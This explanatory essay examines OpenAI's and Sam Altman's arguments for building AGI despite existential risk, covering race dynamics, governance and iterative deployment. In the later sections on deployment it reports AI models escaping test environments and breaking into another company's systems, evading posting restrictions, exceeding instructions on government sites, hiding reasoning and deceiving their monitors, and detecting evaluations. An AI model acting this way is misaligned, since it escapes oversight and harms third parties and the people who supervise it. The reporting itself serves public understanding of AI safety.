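# How Sam Altman and OpenAI have justified building AGI while acknowledging catastrophic risk

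## Why did Altman help found OpenAI if he thought AI might end the world?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which it pursues mainly by trying to build AGI itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI defined AGI as AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans". Earlier in 2015, Altman had warned that such technology could wipe out humanity.

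Altman gave a much-quoted version of the warning in early June 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds young startups. Mike Curtis, Airbnb's head of engineering, was interviewing him on stage at the company's Open Air conference. In Business Insider's coverage of the event, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, Weinberger (2015) quotes Altman as predicting that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", although "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a longer, more tentative version, in which Altman begins with "I think", adds "sort of" to the prediction, and describes the great companies as "created with serious machine learning". TechRadar describes the line as a joke.

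The remark was probably a joke, at least in part. Altman hedged three times in a row and gave no probability, and the same interview also covered a market bubble, nuclear power and quarrelling co-founders. But he also told Curtis that in Barack Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, treated the concern as sincere in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* and observed that $100 billion was roughly 10,000 times the institute's own research grants. The remark shows that Altman had AI catastrophe in mind and was comfortable investing in AI anyway, but it doesn't show how likely he thought catastrophe was. An essay he had published a few months earlier is much better evidence of his beliefs.

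### What Altman was afraid of

Altman's 2015 essay *Machine intelligence, part 1* is about superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), now usually called superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. He called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill everyone.

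In Altman's scenario, an AI system that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals, pushed far enough, could make use of resources that people are now using. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without ill will towards bacteria. He added that survival is a useful step towards many other goals, so a system might come to protect itself even if nobody programmed it to.

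Altman didn't think a harmless goal would be enough to make an AI safe. Developers typically build a program to optimise some measure of success, and as a student in Stanford's AI lab he had learned that programs often do well on the measure in ways their developers didn't foresee. Alignment is researchers' term for the general problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

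The danger is greater if AI improves quickly. Once AI can do the research that produces stronger AI, and the stronger AI continues that research, progress may look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". People would have little time to notice a badly chosen goal and fix it. Altman allowed that the change might instead be so gradual that people would barely perceive it, and he declined to say whether SMI was ten years away or a hundred. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive SMI.

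In the second part of the essay, which mostly argues for government regulation, he granted that SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems but wrote that this outcome "is not the default case". Within months of publishing the essay, he was recruiting people to build SMI.

### The argument he put to Musk

On 25 May 2015, less than two weeks before the Airbnb interview, Altman sent Musk a short email. It became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. Its reasoning goes like this:

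1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI. (Altman had been "thinking a lot" about whether it was possible, and his answer was "almost definitely not".)
2. So somebody will develop it.
3. It would be good for that somebody not to be Google.
4. So a group with better arrangements should try to get there first.

Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI lab, the year before. As an alternative, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" run from Y Combinator. He hoped to hire many of the field's top fifty or so people, pay them like startup employees, and have a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

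In a 24 June email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that the lab's mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

The argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, or even likely to turn out well. If AI is coming regardless, a pessimist has as much reason as an optimist to want careful people leading its development. Altman could therefore believe everything in *Machine intelligence, part 1* and still found OpenAI without contradicting himself.

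But the essay is about a machine that nobody controls, while the founders' letters are largely about the wrong person controlling one. In February 2016, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms for running the company would let him become the dictator. Who owns AGI matters enormously if people can steer it, but if they can't, a well-meaning owner helps only by doing better alignment research or being more willing to stop.

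Altman has continued to worry about who controls AGI. In an April 2026 blog post quoted by Euronews (2026), he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and proposed sharing the technology so widely that no one holds the ring. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 he was describing a race between democracies and authoritarian states. The rival had changed from Google to foreign governments, but the argument was similar.

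### The upside, and why it doesn't settle when to build

Besides pointing to rivals, OpenAI has justified building AGI by its potential benefits. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company described AGI as a source of abundance and scientific discovery. It wrote that because the upside is so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". OpenAI also acknowledged the dangers and promised to operate "as if these risks are existential".

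The word "forever" weakens the argument, because a case for building AGI eventually is not necessarily a case for building it soon. A simplified calculation shows the difference.

*Illustration, with invented numbers. A catastrophe is worth 0, and ten years of delay costs 5 points of lost benefits.*

| Choice | Chance AGI goes well | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | n/a | n/a | 1 |
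| Build it now | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Build it ten years later, after more safety research | 90% | 95 | 85.5 |

Building now beats never building by 80 to 1, which is OpenAI's point, but waiting beats building now. This holds as long as ten years of research raises the odds of success above 80 ÷ 95, or about 84%. At 82%, waiting would be worth 77.9, and building now would win. Making the upside ten times larger (1,000 now, 950 later) doesn't change that break-even. A larger upside therefore strengthens the case for building AGI at all, but not for building it now rather than later.

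Whether AI's potential benefits justify building it without delay depends on how much safer a delay would make it and whether anyone can actually bring one about. A lab that pauses alone may only lose its place to a competitor. The argument from AI's benefits therefore depends on the claim that opens Altman's email to Musk, that it is almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.

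### Could anyone have stopped it?

Altman gave Musk no reasons for "almost definitely not", but an obvious one is that many firms and countries want the technology, and a ban in one place doesn't bind the others. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his co-founders a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, an exchange that OpenAI (2024) published in its reply to his lawsuit. Altman's premise seems fairly safe if it means that AI can't be stopped permanently and everywhere.

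But advanced AI is easier to slow down than a technology that a lone programmer could build in a garage, because it turned out to need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. Sutskever wrote that July that the lab had to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and increase its hardware spending exponentially each year. Few organisations can spend that much, and fewer can do it unnoticed.

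OpenAI later said, in 2023, that it expected coordination among AGI developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) foresaw periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In September 2026, four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

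Talking about coordination doesn't show that labs coordinated, and a lawsuit's allegation is weak evidence that any of them slowed down. Still, if labs can agree on a pace in 2026, with vastly more money at stake, it is hard to argue that a similar agreement wasn't worth attempting in 2015. In the email, Altman goes from saying that nobody can stop AI to saying that they should build it, without considering whether they could try to slow everyone down, though he did pursue regulation separately. The belief that someone else will build AGI can also be self-fulfilling, because every lab founded on it adds another competitor trying to build AGI.

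### Did OpenAI restrain the race or speed it up?

OpenAI behaved like a competitor from its first day. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to the new staff, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that they would hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In July 2017, Sutskever listed what the lab needed, including the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

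A defender would say that Altman helped found OpenAI to reduce the risk from AI. A lab can't influence how AGI arrives if it is far behind its rivals, and OpenAI makes this argument in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, which says that safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". A careful lab that is two years ahead can also stop for two years just before the dangerous systems appear, and study them while its rivals catch up.

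Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought this defence failed on the facts because no lead had lasted. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he noted that DeepMind had believed it was ahead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic then had language models comparable to OpenAI's GPT within months, as did small startups with image generators like its DALL-E. He argued that the research "moved everyone forward together" and used up time that safety researchers needed. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. That would leave alignment researchers eight years to prepare instead of twenty, although he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

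Alexander also blamed the founding itself. People worried about alignment in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race, and they hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, could go slowly and get things right. OpenAI's arrival ended that hope. Nobody can now check whether DeepMind would have gone slowly with Google's money behind it and no serious challenger.

Part of Alexander's evidence can also be used to support Altman's argument. If several companies could match OpenAI's models within months, they may have been close already, in which case the technology was coming with or without OpenAI, roughly as Altman had told Musk. But matching a model is easier than building the first one, because a rival that has seen a method work knows where to spend its money, and investors have evidence that the method is worth funding.

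The record since 2023 mostly favours Alexander. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, having left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Altman's argument could justify a new lab for any of them, or for anyone else who distrusts the current leader, and each new lab adds a competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the AI boom might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise traces a "race-like dynamic" to the split between them. These are journalists' assessments, not measurements, and nobody knows how many years sooner AGI might arrive because of OpenAI, but evidence that OpenAI has delayed it is much harder to find than evidence that it has sped it up.

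### Was OpenAI the safer builder?

A lab that sped up the race might still have been worth founding if it would develop AGI more safely than Google. In his email, Altman proposed a structure with a nonprofit in place of shareholders, but he gave no evidence about Google's conduct. In 2023 OpenAI listed three parts of its structure that were meant to keep its incentives sound: a nonprofit that governed the company, a cap on investors' returns, and a promise in the Charter to help a rival in the last stage of AGI development instead of racing it. OpenAI has since abolished the cap. It has kept the other two, though it is unclear how firmly they bind the company.

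The nonprofit still formally controls OpenAI. OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars of compute. On 28 October 2025, it restructured that arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as earn money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation initially held 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

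Critics doubt that the Foundation's control of the company is real, since nearly the same people sit on both boards. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile audit, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. The second, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined only in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition, considers the restructuring a loss for the public but credits the Foundation's safety committee with some independence, because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

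The coalition is most worried about an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". An agreement requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It is not public whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

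OpenAI said in 2023 that it capped investors' returns so that they wouldn't push the company to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported, and every shareholder now owns ordinary stock. That includes the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which will receive extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), now ranks the Foundation as the largest charity in the US. Its money may do a great deal of good, but the Foundation would lose a fortune if it used its power to halt a dangerous but lucrative model.

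OpenAI's Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander welcomed the clause in 2023 and asked who would decide whether a rival qualified, and what would count as AGI. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly. Not For Private Gain points out that the clause is still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, and that the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to adopt the Charter. Euronews therefore went too far when it reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside because Altman's new principles leave the promise out. The coalition also cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end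 of 2026, which would mean the two-year window is already open.

The smaller signs are mixed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time of the restructuring. But OpenAI also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), which a company interested only in raising money would not do. OpenAI's structure, though weakened, still gives its directors a duty on safety that directors of an ordinary company like Google's parent don't have. But OpenAI's claim to be the better builder rested heavily on that structure, and most of the changes have made it more like the companies it was founded to beat.

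Musk asked a court to rule on exactly this. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and sought $150 billion for a charitable trust along with the unwinding of the for-profit structure. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit in 2017, with majority ownership and himself as chief executive, and had left after the others refused. (Altman wrote during that quarrel that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!")

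*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had filed too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stresses that the jury did not reach the merits. The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI's founders broke a binding promise when they changed its structure. Musk has said he will appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

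## Does releasing AI step by step make it safer?

OpenAI also bases its claim to be the safer builder on what it calls iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successively stronger models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. In a retrospective on its first ten years, OpenAI called this "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard.

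In 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but at first declined to release it in full, for fear of misuse. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry was "obviously" misplaced in retrospect, but that it led the company to its policy of iterative deployment.

### The case for gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. The argument contains three claims that can be true or false independently of each other.

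One argument for gradual release is that developers learn from real use. No lab can foresee everything people will do with a model, and OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. Altman (2023), in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, added that OpenAI runs its most capable models on its own services, so it can watch for misuse and act on it.

Another argument for gradual release is that it gives society time to adapt. People who have used a model can form their own view of it, and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman told senators that public discussion of AI had advanced dramatically since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because people had used AI themselves.

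OpenAI also hoped to have fewer "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, a mistake will probably be small enough to correct.

OpenAI also called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to rise. This argument supports building strong models more than releasing them, since a lab could study them for years without selling them.

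Altman gave GPT-4 as an example of the policy. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving the model before releasing it in March 2023. Outside experts tried to make it produce falsehoods, hateful content and information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI said the finished model refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time. It then offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers, following what Altman described as a practice of releasing models to gradually larger groups.

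Six months of testing is a significant delay for a company with competitors. But the dates also mean that OpenAI had already developed GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, so the public was getting used to a weaker model than the one OpenAI had. OpenAI could use what it learned from ChatGPT's first users to adjust GPT-4 and add safeguards, but not to decide whether to build it.

### What OpenAI has learned from use

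The claim about learning from use has the best evidence. After two years of letting developers build on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it had found limitations in existing tests of language models.

A more recent case involved a model that OpenAI built to work unattended for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to the model and then saw failures that its tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Despite instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, it once got around its restrictions and posted the results on a public site. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already copied the method in it.

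OpenAI paused access, created new tests from the failures, and built a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

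It did show the value of trying a model on a few people before many, but those people worked for OpenAI. A lab can learn a lot from watching people use a model without releasing it to the public, so this case supports careful testing more than it supports selling each new model.

### Can weak systems prepare anyone for strong ones?

Altman showed a draft of the 2023 post to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment. Soares praised parts of it, including the promise to treat the risks as existential. But he didn't think deploying weak systems would help, because he expected developers to have only one chance to get a stronger system right. Working with systems too weak to escape human control wouldn't prepare developers for one that could, and if that system's first failure were fatal, they couldn't learn from it. He also suspected that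 the policy was a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

OpenAI's best reply is that there may be no such break between weak and strong systems. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the next model will resemble the current one, and most lessons should carry over.

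How far lessons from earlier models carry over depends partly on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, which the next section covers. But Soares's objection would still partly stand even if AI improved steadily. A model that can almost deceive its overseers may be close in ability to one that can do so reliably, but the consequences would be very different. OpenAI conceded some of this in the 2025 post, where it described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems".

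The long-running model's failures fit both views. They were mild and OpenAI fixed them, as the company would predict. But they were also new, and tests designed around earlier models hadn't caught them.

For years, researchers have checked models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. In a more worrying report from November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), anonymous sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. These models haven't caused a catastrophe, but this is the kind of failure Soares had in mind, where a safeguard works on weaker models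 and stops working on stronger ones.

Soares also rejected the idea that safety research needed ever stronger models. He thought capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that if progress on capabilities had stopped in 2023, researchers would still have had many years of useful work, such as figuring out what goes on inside existing models. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that alignment researchers had told him they were fully occupied with existing systems. One said that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

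OpenAI can fairly answer that some problems only appear in stronger models, such as the long-running model's persistence, which nobody could have studied in GPT-2. But Soares can accept that and still object to the pace, because a lab can use strong models for safety research and also give itself enough time to do it. The ratio OpenAI proposed in 2023 is a reasonable test, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have done well on it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman explaining new restrictions that August on the grounds that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

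### Real gradualism would wait

Alexander's main objection was that OpenAI wasn't following its own argument. A company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and released GPT-4 in March. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them. He granted that OpenAI was gradual in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

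His version of the rule is too strict. Society never finishes adapting to a technology, so a lab that waited for full adaptation would wait forever while its rivals carried on. But that doesn't justify leaving only a few months between releases. A workable rule could require something definite before each release, such as an independent audit, which OpenAI recommended in 2023.

OpenAI has also supplied some evidence for Alexander's side. Three years after releasing ChatGPT, it wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world "still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search". If so, most people still had an outdated idea of what AI could do after several years of frequent releases.

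OpenAI has kept releasing models quickly. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Altman wrote in *Our principles* that society has to understand and integrate each level of capability, which "requires time". More frequent releases make each step smaller, but they don't give society more time to adapt.

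### Did OpenAI change its plans when the risks grew?

In the 2023 post, OpenAI said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because deployment was empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. Soares had told Altman that this promise was too vague to understand. The draft he saw didn't include the words "around continuous deployment", which clarify what would change but not what would trigger the change.

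The 2025 post said more specifically that, if a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. But in the same post, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the view of AGI it had since abandoned. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). His complaint matters for the promise because, if OpenAI regards holding back GPT-2 as a mistake, anyone there who wants to hold back a later model has a harder case to make.

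OpenAI had to make that choice repeatedly in 2026. On 7 August, the month after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have a critical level of cyber capability. It slowed the model's release, which may have been a first for a leading lab, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause in such circumstances.

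OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

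Within weeks, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as posing a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). The added safeguards may have justified the release. But Britain's AI Security Institute later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation.

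OpenAI paused training again in late September. Fortune's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents had escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend, despite the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

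On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar adds that it reportedly tried to hide what it had and hadn't done during its tasks.

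This was an expensive decision. Users had expected a major improvement, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity. OpenAI later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin, 2026).

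OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A lab would do this whether it had fixed the problems or only trained the model until it passed the tests, so the release alone doesn't show which happened. The two are hard to tell apart when a model is prone to deception.

OpenAI changed its plans more than a cynical reader of the 2023 post would have predicted. But it made the first changes only after its models had attacked another company, and OpenAI itself decides when the condition applies. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but still considers it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company.

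### When the strongest models stay inside

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some think training should stop. OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

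The claim that society adapts step by step becomes much weaker if the strongest models stay internal. People can't get used to a system they have never used, and a legislator who tries the public version will underestimate what the strongest models can do. If a lab stops releasing models but keeps training them, the gap between its public and internal models widens. An eventual release, or a theft, could then cause the sudden transition that OpenAI wanted to avoid. The lab would also lose the one kind of gradualism that Alexander credited OpenAI with.

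The faster AI research moves, the more progress a delay in release hides from the public. Fortune reports that OpenAI's AI agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. Output isn't the same as progress, but if AI progressed three times as fast, a six-month delay would hide as much progress as an eighteen-month delay used to.

Even so, withholding a model may be what OpenAI promised in 2023. The promise was about deployment, and it would be perverse to release a model that deceives its supervisors so that people can get used to it. Society can also learn about a model without using it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. People who follow the news now know roughly what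 such systems can do. Labs could go further by publishing test results and giving governments access to the models.

The safety benefit of releasing AI step by step depends on labs being open about failures as well as successes. According to Jackson, OpenAI seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

Keeping a model internal also does not reduce the danger it poses during training and testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's recent policies reflect the same view. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning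 run. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

This is a substantial change from 2023, when OpenAI presented public release as the best way to learn how to handle AGI. If a model can do serious damage before release, a lab has to be willing to stop training it, and OpenAI has now paused training twice. But the company has not concluded that it should stop building stronger models. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

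## Does building AGI sooner make it safer?

In 2023, OpenAI argued that building AGI sooner could be safer because the dangerous period that follows might unfold more slowly. Most people who fear AGI would rather it arrive later, so that researchers have longer to prepare.

OpenAI made this argument in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, attached to the sentence about having to "figure out how to get it right". (Some reposts also print the footnote in the main text, which makes it look more prominent than it was.) The argument concerns how long it will take to build AGI (timelines) and how long it will then take to get from the first AGI to far stronger systems (takeoff). Each can be short or long, and OpenAI wrote that "many of us" considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations.

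| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Little time to prepare, but more time to react once AGI exists (OpenAI's choice) | Little time before AGI or after it |
| Long timelines | More time both before and after | More time to prepare, but little time to react |

Long timelines with a slow takeoff look even better, since people would have extra time both before AGI arrives and during the takeoff. But nobody can choose both the timeline and the takeoff speed. A lab can affect when AGI arrives, and OpenAI thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely.

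### Why hurrying might slow things down later

OpenAI's main safety argument for building AGI sooner was compute overhang, which is available computing power that AI developers have not yet used. Suppose a lab discovers how to build AGI when the first version needs nearly all the computing power anyone can afford. Making it much stronger would take time because the lab would need more chips. If the discovery came ten years later, when the same system needed only a small fraction of the world's chips, the lab could quickly train a far larger version or run a vast number of copies.

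Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, guessed at a fuller version of the reasoning, though he hadn't asked OpenAI. In his version, people could probably cope with an AI somewhat smarter than themselves, which he labelled IQ 200, but perhaps not with one at IQ 1000, so they would want as much time as possible between the two. IQ 200 systems would be dangerous enough for researchers to learn from, and probably cooperative enough to help with alignment research.

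If researchers had already found most of the good algorithms by then, a lab could make much more progress only by buying more compute, which is slow and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers can't easily find $1 billion for the next set, and people would probably notice if terrorists or a rogue AI placed such an order. Alexander's version of the argument concerns undiscovered algorithms as much as unused chips, because if researchers had held back, an IQ 200 system might discover the missing algorithms itself and reach IQ 1000 unnoticed.

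OpenAI also thought short timelines were "more amenable to coordination". It didn't explain why, but few groups could build leading models in 2023, and a handful of companies can agree on limits more easily than dozens. OpenAI added in the footnote that AGI seemed to need so much compute that the world would know who was working on it. Both advantages would shrink as chips became cheaper and more groups could afford them.

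Even if all this is right, hurrying only makes sense if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, and there is a decent case that it is. Alexander pointed out that alignment researchers studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s wouldn't have learned anything useful. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives more recent examples from his work as OpenAI's chief scientist. One is that researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reasoned in writing.

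Governments may also need to see a danger before they act. Alexander imagined that an AI killing a few people with a drone might finally persuade everyone to cooperate. Such a warning would be much more useful five years before superintelligence than five months before.

### What a pause would do

The overhang argument is also an argument against pausing AI development, because chips could accumulate during the pause.

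*Illustration, with invented numbers. Available compute triples every year, and developers normally use all of it for their largest training run. The level at the start is 1.*

| Year | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9, as soon as the pause ends |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |

After a two-year pause, developers can make a ninefold jump (3 × 3) in a single step. Without the pause, they would have spent a year working with a system at level 3 before moving on to level 9. Because they skip that year, they will first encounter any problem that emerges at level 3 when they are already at level 9.

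But the jump only takes developers to level 9, which they would have reached by then anyway. The pause gives researchers a second year to study the system at level 1, in place of a year with a stronger model. That could be a bad trade, but it is much less alarming than a ninefold jump sounds.

The jump would also be this large only if chips and capital kept growing at the same rate throughout the pause. Companies buy AI chips largely because they expect to train and sell better models, so they would probably buy fewer during a ban. If compute grew 50% a year instead of tripling, the jump at the end would be 2.25-fold. Even if growth then returned to its old rate, developers would reach level 9 about fifteen months late.

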